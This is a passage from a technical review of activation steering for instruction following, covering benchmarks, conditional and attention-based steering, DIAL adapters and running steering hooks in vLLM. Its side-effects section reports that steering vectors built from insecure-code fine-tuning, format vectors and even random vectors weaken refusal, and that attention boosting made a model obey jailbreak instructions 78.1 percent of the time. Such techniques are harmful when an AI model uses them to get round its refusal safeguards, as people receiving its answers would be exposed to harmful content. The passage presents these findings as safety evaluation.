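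| Success (%) | All concepts | Surface form and format | Tone and discourse | Persona, topic and framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

The rates average over every strength, including those far too weak or too strong, so a developer who tuned the strength would do better. The ranking is discouraging for instruction adherence because the lowest group includes JSON objects, lowercase text and fixed numbers of bullet points. Steering strongly enough to produce these formats may ruin the text, which would also fit the results for formatting traits in *What Can We Actually Steer?*.

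The best steering strength varied a great deal between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. For some concepts, only a narrow range of strengths separated under-steering from over-steering.

To predict the outcome, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write six tokens, then ran the same tokens through the model without the vector. Because the text is identical in both runs, any difference between the states comes from the steering. They measured the size of this difference and how closely it aligned with the steering vector at several tokens and layers, and tracked how both measures changed from token to token. A classifier made of many small decision trees then predicted one of the three outcomes from these measurements.

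They scored the classifier with macro-F1. For each outcome, F1 combines the share of the classifier's predictions that were right with the share of actual cases it found. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so success, which is rare, counts as much as each of the two kinds of failure. For difference-in-means vectors, the score was about 0.8 on new prompts for familiar concepts and about 0.7 on 30 concepts absent from the training data. The classifier found 87 to 93 percent of over-steered replies. It was weakest on successful replies, mistaking 20 to 37 percent of them for under-steered ones.

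The direction of the change in the states predicted the outcome better than its size did, and over three quarters of the classifier's predictive power came from the first two tokens. Apparently, whether the steering is too strong is often settled almost as soon as the reply begins.

Choosing a strength this way takes less computation. For each request, Fan and colleagues ranked the possible strengths by predicted chance of success and tried up to 20 of them, stopping at the first that worked. This found a working strength for about 98 percent as many requests as an exhaustive search, while generating about 11 percent as many tokens. A judge still has to confirm each success, and the classifier needs thousands of labelled replies for training. The largest model tested had three billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the same signals appear in larger models.

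### How steering compares with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on a large scale. It used lists of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tested whether each method could make two Gemma 2 models work each concept into their answers to unrelated requests. The prompted models received an instruction to include the concept, written by another language model, followed by the request. The steered models received only the request.

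A language model then gave every reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, for answering the request and for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, whereas an ordinary average of 2, 0 and 2 would be 1.33. A fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the request therefore earns nothing. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths on five requests and tested it on five others. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

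| Overall score (0 to 2) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The prompt scores differ slightly because each layer has its own list of concepts. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and ReFT-r1 learns its vector by training on examples instead of averaging states. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the trained vector scored 0.633 at layer 10, close to the prompt's 0.698. The gap widened in the larger model mainly because prompting improved, so it may be wider still in current models, which follow instructions far better.

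The benchmark may understate what a simple vector can do. The examples with a concept came from GPT-4o-mini, and those without it came from the Gemma model itself, in answer to different requests. The average difference between the two sets could therefore include the models' writing styles and the topics of the requests. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) identifies this kind of contamination as a cause of degraded text. Removing it improved on plain difference-in-means by up to 151 percent across three models and four sets of steering targets, including AxBench.

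The sparse-autoencoder scores depend heavily on the labels attached to the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a steering strength for each feature. Steering then did about as well as the LoRA baseline on several of the forums, but prompting still did better. They also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some replies that clearly contained the target concept. They defend the method but describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

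Steering sometimes works better than prompting. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) compares the two as ways to make a model ask seven kinds of questions. Prompting did fairly well on two kinds and worse than steering on the other five. As elsewhere, very strong steering reduced fluency and correct formatting.

AxBench shows that a vector is a poor replacement for a prompt when the goal is to bring in a concept. Its steered models weren't given the instruction, so it doesn't show whether a vector helps a model that already has it. The prompt scored only about half of the maximum, which leaves room for improvement. *DIAL* (2026) reran the prompt alone, which scored 1.049, and reached 1.198 by adding a trained steering adapter, though that adapter is far more elaborate than a fixed vector. For fixed vectors, the closest evidence is still the IFEval test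 by Stolfo and colleagues, in which adding a vector to the written instruction gave a noticeable gain in two of four models. These results favor writing the instruction first and then measuring how much a vector improves on it.

### Side effects on other behaviour

A steering vector can also change behaviour unrelated to its purpose. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied a severe case called emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. The paper tested whether a vector could transfer this behaviour to a model that had not been trained on the examples.

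They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Then they ran the copy and the original on the same programming requests and averaged the difference between their internal states. This average served as the steering vector, which they added to the original model while it read a prompt and began its reply. They tested six open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on two standard sets of harmful requests. A reply counted only if a judge found it both harmful and coherent:

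| Harmful and coherent replies, range over six models (%) | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 to 2.9 | 0 to 4.3 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.6 to 21.7 | 6.7 to 32.7 |
| Original model with the vector | 11.2 to 57.5 | 15.3 to 62.0 |

In every model, the vector did more harm than the fine-tuning it came from. The steered replies also contained less stray programming content than the fine-tuned copies' replies, which made them easier for someone with bad intentions to use.

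As a control, Cao and colleagues built a vector in the same way from secure code and added it to Qwen3.5 27B. The rate was 0 percent on both sets, and almost every reply was coherent. The harm therefore depends on what the vector contains, not on steering itself. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports all raised the rate in the same model.

Both test sets consist of direct requests for harmful material, so the results show a loss of refusal across many subjects. They are weaker evidence of whether a steered model would volunteer harmful views in ordinary conversation, which is how researchers first recognised emergent misalignment.

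A developer who wants JSON output would not build a vector from insecure code, so these rates don't carry over to format vectors. But Cao and colleagues cite work by Xiong and others, who found that vectors meant to enforce formats such as JSON made models easier to jailbreak, that is, to trick into answering harmful requests. They also cite a study by Korznikov and others in which even random vectors weakened refusal, so choosing training examples carefully can't rule out this effect.

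### What to measure besides adherence

To find damage that an adherence check misses, a developer needs to run the same requests without the hook and with it at deployment strength, then compare more than the format of the outputs.

A large rise or fall in perplexity is a warning sign of repetition. Stolfo and colleagues looked for very low perplexity, but in *A Coin Flip Per Token* perplexity rose with repetition. Reply length is another easy check on fluency. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths.

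Standard benchmarks can miss a collapse in coherence. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 7B, declines in knowledge or fluency scores did not predict the loss of coherence under persona steering. A judge model or a person therefore needs to check the steered replies against the original request.

Measuring task accuracy requires questions with known answers, asked under the same instruction that the vector is meant to strengthen, as in Kang and Kim's maths test. The shop could use past orders for which the correct reply is on file. Counting the requests where the hook made the reply worse is also useful, because an improved average can hide them.

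Tests of unrelated behaviour should at least include harmful requests that the model normally refuses and harmless ones that it normally answers. They should also count incoherent replies separately. When Cao and colleagues raised the steering strength in Qwen3.5 27B, the share of replies that were both harmful and coherent rose from 0.3 to 37 percent and then fell to zero. Only 4 of the 313 replies at that last setting were coherent, so the drop reflects incoherence rather than a return to safe behaviour.

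## Adjusting the edit to the token, the input and the desired level

Much of the damage from steering comes from applying the same edit to every request and token. A hook can calculate, for each request or each token, whether to steer and how strongly. Researchers have based that calculation on the topic of the request, the position of the instruction in the prompt, the model's probabilities, and measurements of what a written instruction does inside the model.

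### Steering only when the input matches

A refusal vector added to every request makes a model refuse harmless ones too, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, a paper presented at ICLR 2025, added a switch. Their method, CAST, uses a condition vector c, a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The hook adds the refusal vector v only if the model's state h passes a test against c:

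h′ = h + f × strength × v

f = 1 if similarity(h, part of h along c) > threshold, and 0 otherwise

The similarity is the cosine similarity. For h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the part of h along c is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would switch the steering on. In some layers, harmful prompts have lower similarity than other prompts, so the hook steers when the similarity is below the threshold. In the eight-billion-parameter model Hermes 2 Pro, the hook checked layer 7 and steered when the similarity was under 0.048.

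To find c, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one. They averaged the model's states over all the tokens of each prompt and took the direction along which these averages varied most. A search then chose the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison that best separated the two sets. They tested the result on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones:

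| Refusals, without CAST → with CAST (%) | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

Developers can join conditions with "or", for instance to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. They can also reverse a condition, so that the model refuses everything except one topic. The shop could try this to limit its assistant to questions about orders. Reversal worked better for topics far from the others in meaning, such as hate speech, than for closer ones, such as legal opinions.

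CAST's weak point is the threshold that switches steering on. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, most maths problems fell on the harmful side of this threshold. The steered models refused them, and accuracy on two maths benchmarks was 0 percent in every model tested. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that when CAST was used to reduce toxic language, steering often didn't switch on, especially in Gemma 2 2B, so toxicity fell only a little. Both papers propose competing methods, but one would expect a single threshold on a single direction to fail in both ways.

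CAST also adapts only to the request. Lee and colleagues describe a condition that could respond to generated text as well, but according to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), their implementation checks it only while the model reads the prompt. Once the steering is on, it stays on for the whole reply. Lee and colleagues tested CAST on refusal, so it is unclear how well a condition would work for a format rule.

### Raising attention to the written instruction

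If the instruction is already in the prompt, a hook can strengthen its effect without a steering vector. In each layer, a token's attention weights add up to 1, and the hook raises the weights on the instruction's tokens. This method needs no example pairs, but the developer has to specify where the instruction starts and ends.

*Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstABoost, which multiplies every attention weight on an instruction token by a number M, then divides all the weights by their new total so that they add up to 1. If the instruction receives 10 percent of a token's attention and M is 10, the instruction's weight rises from 0.1 to 1.0 while the rest stays at 0.9. Dividing by the total of 1.9 then gives the instruction 53 percent. InstABoost uses the same multiplier in every layer and at every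 token. Guardieiro and colleagues chose M between 2 and 20 for each task, keeping only values at which the text stayed reasonably fluent.

They compared it with a plain instruction and with steering vectors in Llama 3 8B:

| Success (%) | AI persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Question answering | Avoiding toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 86.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| Best vector built from examples | 58.5 | 52.7 | 66.2 | 59.0 | 48.0 |
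| Random vector | 25.5 | 3.3 | 82.5 | 53.5 | 31.0 |
| InstABoost | 92.5 | 87.0 | 78.1 | 60.5 | 61.0 |

The method helped with personas and emotions but made no real difference to question answering or toxicity. The jailbreak column counts harmful replies, so a higher score there means worse safety. The model never complied when given the instruction alone, but it complied 78.1 percent of the time when the method boosted attention to that instruction. Boosting evidently strengthens any text the developer marks, including instructions the model was trained to resist, so the marked span should not include anything a customer writes. A random vector broke the model's refusals even more often, which fits the earlier evidence that weakening refusal doesn't require a particular direction.

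SpotLight, a method by Venkateswaran and Contractor, sets a target for the instruction's share of attention and adds to the weights only as needed to reach it, so an instruction that already receives enough attention gets no boost. When Kang and Kim reran it on Llama 3.1 8B, the recommended target of 30 percent lowered prompt-level accuracy on IFEval from 73.5 to 59.7 percent. A target of 10 percent, which they picked because it did best on IFEval, raised accuracy to 76.3 percent. SpotLight applies the same target to every token, though a token in the middle of a sum may need nearly all its attention for the numbers.

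### Rejecting implausible edits

DIRECTER, which Kang and Kim published in March 2026, checks the steered model against the unsteered one. It too raises attention to the instruction, but does so by changing the key-value cache. For every earlier token, each layer of the model stores in this cache a key, which helps determine how much attention the token receives, and a value, which is the information the token passes on. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100.

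That is a drastic edit, and changing the factor has little effect, since accuracy was about the same for factors from 10 to 100,000. Kang and Kim therefore control the steering strength by changing how many layers they edit. To rank the layers by influence, DIRECTER steers them one at a time before the reply begins and measures how much each one disturbs the attention outputs throughout the model.

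For each new token, the method then goes through these steps:

1. Run the model without steering and note the probability of its favourite token.
2. Run it again with all layers steered and note the new favourite.
3. Accept the steered result if the unsteered model gave the new favourite at least half the probability of its own.
4. Otherwise drop the less influential half of the layers and try again.
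5. If no layers remain, use the unsteered result.

Suppose the unsteered model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5 and an opening brace 0.3. If steering makes the brace the most likely token, DIRECTER accepts it because 0.3 is more than half of 0.5. It would reject a token with an unsteered probability of 0.01, and rejecting such tokens prevents most garbled text. When the unsteered model's second most likely token has less than half the probability of the first, no other token could be accepted, so DIRECTER skips the steered runs.

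The same test limits how much DIRECTER can help. The method can correct the next token when the unsteered model gives the correct and incorrect tokens similar probabilities, but not when it strongly favours the incorrect one. If the unsteered model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and the brace 0.05, the reply starts with "Sure" and breaks the JSON rule, however strongly the steering favours the brace.

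Close calls seem to be common enough for this to matter. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on IFEval and on the maths problems with a format rule:

| Accuracy (%) | IFEval, prompt level | Maths, correct format | Maths, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Written instruction and worked examples | 74.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| SpotLight, 30 percent target | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
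| SpotLight, 10 percent target | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

DIRECTER corrected the format without the loss of accuracy that SpotLight caused, though a few worked examples in the prompt did just as well on the maths problems. DIRECTER had a clearer advantage on IFEval, where examples hardly helped. In an LLM judge's ratings, the share of replies that achieved the prompt's main goal rose from 84.8 to 91.7 percent, and text quality did not change.

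The gains were smaller in most of the other models. IFEval accuracy rose from 61.3 to 61.6 percent in Llama 3.2 1B, from 63.9 to 67.1 percent in Qwen2.5 3B, from 72.4 to 74.4 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 81.6 to 83.5 percent in Qwen2.5 14B.

Kang and Kim also added the plausibility check to SpotLight and to PASTA, the other attention method they had compared. Both improved, so the check is useful outside their own method. In another test, they scaled the keys of random prompt tokens instead of the instruction's. Average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was 77.5 percent without steering, 79.2 percent with random tokens and 81.8 percent with the instruction's tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore not come from emphasising the instruction.

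For IFEval, Kang and Kim had a language model rewrite the prompts to separate the instruction from the task. Real requests often mix the two. Kang and Kim report that DIRECTER still helps when a simple automatic method finds the instruction, but finding it is easier for a developer with a fixed system prompt, like the shop's.

### Copying what a prompt does at each token

A written instruction also steers a model by changing its internal states, and it usually works better than a steering vector. To measure a prompt's effect at each token, Heyman and Vandeputte had a model write a reply under a prompt that asked for some trait, ran the same reply through the model without that prompt, and took the difference between the states. When they prompted Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the effect was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others. Neither a constant push nor the formula of Stolfo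 and colleagues, which moves every token to the same projection, matches this pattern.

Their replacement keeps a single direction z but calculates the strength from the state h that it is about to edit:

h′ = h + strength × λ(h) × z

λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Training determines the weights w, the number b and z. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, a state of (3, 1) gives λ = 2, so the hook steers. A state of (1, 3) gives −2, which the formula turns into 0, so the hook does not change that token's state.

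Heyman and Vandeputte train the edit mainly on replies in which the prompt worked and the text was coherent, so the result can in principle do better than the prompt it copies. They tried two training goals. One makes the steered states match the prompted states, and the other only makes the prompted reply more likely. On the same format instructions and models that Stolfo and colleagues used, the latter gave these results with an edit at one layer:

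| Format adherence (%) | Phi-3 Mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Strength set for each token | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Written instruction only | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Written instruction and strength set for each token | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the strength can vary between tokens, and that accounts for 44 to 53 points. The comparison slightly disadvantages the constant vector, because neither method's overall strength was tuned after training. The last row is more useful to a developer. Adding the edit to a written instruction raised adherence by 7 to 24 points, much more than the original recipe did. Coherence scores fell by 6 points out of 100 in Mistral, by 2 to 4 in Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, and hardly at all in Gemma 2 9B.

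By itself, the edit did worse than the written instruction in three of the four models. One reason is that five of the twelve format types contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that a direction trained for the whole type can't encode. When those types were excluded, the edit beat the written instruction in two models. Another reason is that, for several formats, training barely moved the steered states closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that a prompt changes more than one direction.

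The method worked better for personas. Heyman and Vandeputte edited every layer, matched the internal states, and compared methods at the same coherence as prompted replies. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering gave a trait score of 83.9 out of 100 and prompting gave 71.6, while in two Llama models the scores were about equal. The all-layer version also beat prompting on AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, scoring 1.120 to 1.075.

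### Defining a level of adherence

The token-by-token edit has to be trained separately for each instruction, and its strength setting has no fixed meaning, so doubling it doesn't make a reply twice as brief. *DIAL* (Distilled Instruction-Adherence Levels, October 2026) addresses both problems by defining what a level of adherence is, then training one small network to produce any level for an instruction supplied as text.

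The definition comes from classifier-free guidance, a technique first used in image generators. A model produces two sets of probabilities for the next token, one with the instruction in the prompt ("prompted") and one without it ("base"). The target at adherence level a is:

target probability ∝ base^(1 − a) × prompted^a

The symbol ∝ means dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. At a = 1 the formula returns the prompted probabilities, and at a = 0 it would return the base ones. Values of a between 0 and 1 weaken the instruction, and values above 1 exaggerate it.

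Take a token with a probability of 0.2 without the instruction and 0.5 with it, and only one alternative, which has 0.8 and 0.5. At a = 2:

token: 0.2⁻¹ × 0.5² = 1.25

alternative: 0.8⁻¹ × 0.5² = 0.3125

probability of the token: 1.25 / (1.25 + 0.3125) = 0.8

The odds show the pattern more clearly. The instruction changes the odds of this token from 1 to 4 into 1 to 1, so it multiplies them by four. Each further step of 1 in a multiplies them by four again:

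| Level a | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the token | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Tokens that the instruction doesn't affect keep the same odds relative to each other at every level. The strength of the edit therefore varies from token to token without anyone having to specify where to apply it. The adherence level is a setting, not a measure of how often the model follows the instruction, so a model at level 2 can still break the rule.

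Guidance works for any instruction and requires no training, but it runs the model twice for every token, and too much guidance damages the text. When Gemma 2 9B had to work a concept into its answers, fluency fell from 1.58 to 1.27 (out of 2) as the level rose from 1 to 2, and above level 2 the overall score declined too. DIAL's training therefore covers levels from 0.5 to 2.

### Distilling the levels into one edit

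Distillation trains one system, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is guidance, and the student is the same model with an adapter, a small trainable network, attached at one layer near the middle. The student's prompt contains only the request. The adapter receives the instruction and the level. In each round of training:

1. The program picks a request, an instruction and a level.
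2. The student writes a reply with the adapter switched on.
3. At every position in that reply, the unsteered model calculates its probabilities with and without the instruction, and the guidance formula combines them into the target.
4. The program adjusts the adapter to bring the student's probabilities closer to the target, with a small penalty for large edits.

The student writes its own practice texts, so the adapter learns to steer from the states that steering produces, including slightly wrong ones. Training requires no model answers or judge. SteerIF, the training set for general instructions, contains 98,625 instructions covering concepts, personas, formats and other requirements. The program pairs these instructions with separate requests.

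At each token, the adapter compares the current state h with its stored states for the instruction and with the 16 most recent edited states. From these it calculates a direction u of length 1, a threshold τ and a number λ between 0 and 1. The threshold and λ depend on the level. The edit itself has two steps:

h_P = h + max(0, τ − u·h) × u

h′ = [λ + (1 − λ) × ‖h‖ / ‖h_P‖] × h_P

The first step moves the state along u just far enough for its projection to reach the threshold, and does nothing if the projection is already high enough. The second step determines how much of the added length to keep. The edit has a closed form, so the hook calculates it directly instead of searching over several rounds.

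If the state is (3, 0), the direction u is (0, 1) and the threshold is 4, the state's projection onto u is 0. The first step therefore adds 4u, which gives (3, 4) and increases the length from 3 to 5. With λ = 1, the hook keeps this state. With λ = 0, it restores the original length by multiplying by 3/5, which gives (1.8, 2.4). The state has then turned towards u without growing, but its projection is 2.4, which is below the threshold. The hook would leave a state of (3, 5) unchanged because its projection is already above the threshold.

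Unlike Stolfo and colleagues' format recipe, DIAL calculates a new direction and threshold at each token and never pulls a state down. It also controls the state's length, which may limit oversteering, since adding a large vector makes a state unusually long. Adapters for different models learned different values of λ, so no single way of handling length seems best.

### What the levels do in practice

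The setting works as a dial. For seven personas that were absent from training, *DIAL* gives these scores out of 100 for Gemma 2 9B:

| | Persona | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 12.1 | 98.3 |
| Steering at level 0.5 | 30.6 | 96.3 |
| Steering at level 1 | 75.8 | 85.9 |
| Steering at level 1.5 | 87.9 | 79.0 |
| Steering at level 2 | 90.9 | 73.9 |
| Written instruction | 92.6 | 84.2 |

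Writing the desired level into the prompt doesn't achieve this. Gemma's persona score was 91.0 when the prompt asked it to follow the persona at level 0.5, and 92.8 at level 2. For a request such as "keep it short", which a model can follow too much or too little, the intermediate levels are the main reason to use steering. For a persona at full strength, the prompt gives a better combination of persona and coherence than steering does.

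The levels don't quite match the teacher's. Between levels 1 and 2, the steered model reached 82 to 90 percent of guidance's concept score. The gap may arise because a written instruction can influence every layer, while the adapter edits only one. Llama 3.1 8B had a more serious problem at level 1, where 41.6 percent of its persona replies degenerated into strings of words with little grammar, compared with 5.2 percent of prompted replies. Restricting the model to its 64 most likely tokens removed the problem. Training had compared only the most likely tokens, so the adapter may never have learned to control the rest.

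For rules that a program can check, *DIAL* uses all 541 IFEval prompts and the prompt-level strict score:

| IFEval strict accuracy (%) | No instruction | Steering only, level 2 | Written instruction only | Both, level 1 | Both, best level | Guidance, best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.6 | 53.8 | 72.8 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 49.9 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
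| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 47.5 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.0 | 43.3 | 61.7 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 72.5 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 9.8 | 57.1 | 83.4 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 8.5 | 40.9 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 67.5 | 67.1 |

Steering alone recovers more than half of what the written instruction achieves. That is a lot for an edit at one layer, but too little for a developer to choose it over the instruction. Adding steering at level 1 to the instruction helps in five of the six models. The prompt already brings the model to level 1 and the adapter pushes it further, so "both, level 1" corresponds roughly to guidance at level 2. The best-level columns slightly overstate the methods' performance because they use the level that scored best on the test itself.

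All six models have at most 14 billion parameters. The largest gain, 11.7 points at level 1, came in Ministral, which followed written instructions least well. Much larger current models have less room to improve, and *DIAL* doesn't show whether they would gain at all.

### Why the gain depends on the instruction

Qwen2.5 7B is the exception in the table: adding the adapter didn't beat the written instruction at any level. Part of the explanation lies in the kinds of instruction. Global instructions apply to the whole reply, such as its language, length or format. Local instructions concern particular words or places, such as a required keyword or the first word of a given paragraph. These are the shares of single instructions that two of the models followed:

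| Adherence (%) | Gemma, global | Gemma, local | Qwen, global | Qwen, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 81.1 | 78.6 | 82.0 | 75.3 |
| Both, level 0.5 | 84.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 74.6 |
| Both, level 1 | 86.5 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 75.6 |
| Both, level 2 | 88.3 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 76.6 |

At level 2, Qwen followed local instructions slightly more often, but its adherence to global ones fell by a larger amount. The largest drop, from 100 to 61.3 percent, was on instructions to reply in a particular language. Gemma's adherence to global instructions instead improved as the level rose, while its early gain on local ones disappeared. A developer therefore can't infer from one model which instructions another will follow less often.

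At level 2, all six models followed language instructions less often than with the prompt alone. Five were also worse at following instructions that require a particular word in a particular place, and Gemma's adherence to these fell from 89.5 to 50.0 percent. The test has only 31 instructions of the first type and 38 of the second, so the figures are rough. Still, rules about position are a plausible weak spot for any method that pushes towards an instruction throughout the reply, because the required word has to appear in one place and not elsewhere.

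A smaller adapter, whose Gemma version has about a fifth as many trainable parameters, avoided the problem in Qwen. At level 1, it raised accuracy over the written instruction in all five models tested. Qwen's score rose from 72.3 to 73.6 percent, a difference of about seven prompts out of 541, so the adapter is better described as making little difference in Qwen than as harming it.

The IFEval results also depend on the adapter having been trained on the same types of instruction. The training set excluded instructions worded like those in the test, but it covered all 25 types, including JSON and word limits. On 219 prompts from IFBench, whose 35 types of instruction were not in the training set, Gemma followed 15.9 percent of single instructions and Qwen 18.7 percent with steering alone at level 2, compared with 20.6 and 38.1 percent with the written instruction. Using both, with steering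 at level 1, changed adherence by between −4.3 and +4.4 points across the six models, with gains in four and losses in two. The shop could expect some help with its JSON rule, because the training covered JSON. It would need to test whether the adapter helps at all with a house rule of its own, such as a fixed layout for order numbers.

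## Running activation hooks in a production serving engine

Researchers usually develop steering methods in Hugging Face Transformers, a library that makes it easy to attach a PyTorch hook to any layer. A company with thousands of customers normally runs its model in a serving engine such as vLLM. *vLLM-Lens*, the announcement of a steering plugin from a UK government code repository, reports that vLLM is about ten times faster than Transformers.

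Several of the techniques that make a serving engine fast interfere with a hook that worked in a notebook. The engine mixes many users' requests in one forward pass, replays recorded GPU work without running the Python code around it, splits layers across GPUs, and gives developers little access to internal states. The hook may raise an error, silently do nothing, or steer another user's reply.

### Recorded GPU work skips the hook

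A GPU carries out a forward pass as a long series of small programs called kernels. In eager mode, PyTorch's default, the CPU launches them one at a time while Python code decides what comes next. During a reply, each pass adds only one token per request, so the kernels are short and launching them can take up a significant share of the time. A CUDA graph removes most of this overhead. *CoRun* (2026) explains that the software records the kernels once and then replays the whole sequence with a single launch. According to *Foundry* (2026), turning CUDA graphs off noticeably slows generation.

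Replaying a CUDA graph runs only the recorded GPU work, so it doesn't call PyTorch hooks, which are Python functions. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors*, a guide to debugging CUDA graphs, lists "module hooks not firing" among the faults that give wrong results without an error message. The failure depends on when the developer attached the hook.

If the developer attached the hook after the recording, the replay leaves it out. The hook may still run while the model reads the prompt, because prompts vary so much in length that engines commonly process them in eager mode. It would then steer the prompt but not the rest of the reply. The steering would probably still have a weak effect, so the developer might blame the vector rather than the replay.

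If the developer attached the hook before the recording, the graph includes the addition, so a fixed vector at a fixed strength works. But numbers and decisions in the Python code stay as they were during the recording. NVIDIA gives the example of a function that raises 2 to the power i. Recorded at i = 3, it also returned 8 for i = 4 and i = 5, instead of 16 and 32. A steering strength stored as a Python number would stay fixed in the same way. If an if-statement decides whether to steer, as in CAST, every later request would follow the branch that ran during the recording.

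NVIDIA's remedy is to keep any changeable value at a fixed address in GPU memory and overwrite it before each replay, so that the graph reads the current value. A yes-or-no decision can be a factor in the arithmetic, like f in CAST's formula. If f and the steering strength are both in GPU memory, setting f to 0 turns the steering off without an if-statement.

A crude way to test for a silent failure is to raise the strength in the engine to a level that ruined the text in the notebook. If the replies stay fluent, the hook isn't working.

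### One pass contains many customers' tokens

A hook written in a notebook usually adds its vector to every token in the forward pass, which is fine when there is only one request. vLLM puts the tokens of many requests into the same pass, so the same hook would steer every request.

Suppose customers A and B are each waiting for their next token while the engine reads a five-token prompt from customer C. The layer receives seven rows of numbers, one for A, one for B and five for C. If only B's request needs JSON, the hook has to edit only the second row. On the next pass, B's token may be in a different row, because requests start and finish all the time. Some rows may not belong to any request, since the engine adds dummy tokens to make a batch fit a recorded graph. *CoRun* gives the example of a batch of 31 tokens that the engine pads to 32.

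For each pass, vLLM records where each request's tokens begin and which request they belong to. The *vLLM-Lens* plugin uses these two records to find each request's rows, so it can serve steered and unsteered requests in the same batch. Each request can carry its own vector, layers, strength and token positions, as Cooney shows in *vLLM-lens*, the plugin's package page.

### Large models span several GPUs

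A model too large for one GPU often runs with tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every layer. Each GPU computes part of a layer's output, and the GPUs add up their parts so that each has an identical copy of the residual stream.

A hook that only reads the state can use any of these copies, but a steering hook has to edit all of them, as the one in *vLLM-Lens* does. If it edited one copy out of four, the next layer would combine one part computed from the steered state with three computed from the unsteered state, and the result would match neither. The hook also has to wait until the GPUs have added their parts together. If each of four GPUs added the vector to its own part first, the total would contain the vector four times.

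### The state comes in pieces

Hook code written for Hugging Face Transformers can go wrong in vLLM even on one GPU. vLLM stores the residual stream as two separate tensors, which it calls the hidden state and the residual, and only their sum is the full stream. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) describes a hook that therefore edits the sum. It adds a fixed direction at paragraph breaks to discourage reasoning models from needlessly rechecking their work.

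Vitenko doesn't say what happens if a hook uses only one of the tensors, but we can work it out with simple arithmetic. If the hidden state is (1, 0) and the residual is (2, 4), the full state is their sum, (3, 4).

A hook can add a constant vector to either tensor, because the sum is the same. But a hook that calculates its edit from the state will get the wrong edit if it reads only the hidden state. The VERS hook makes the added vector proportional to the length of the state. The full state has length 5 and the hidden state alone has length 1, so using the hidden state's length would make the steering five times too weak.

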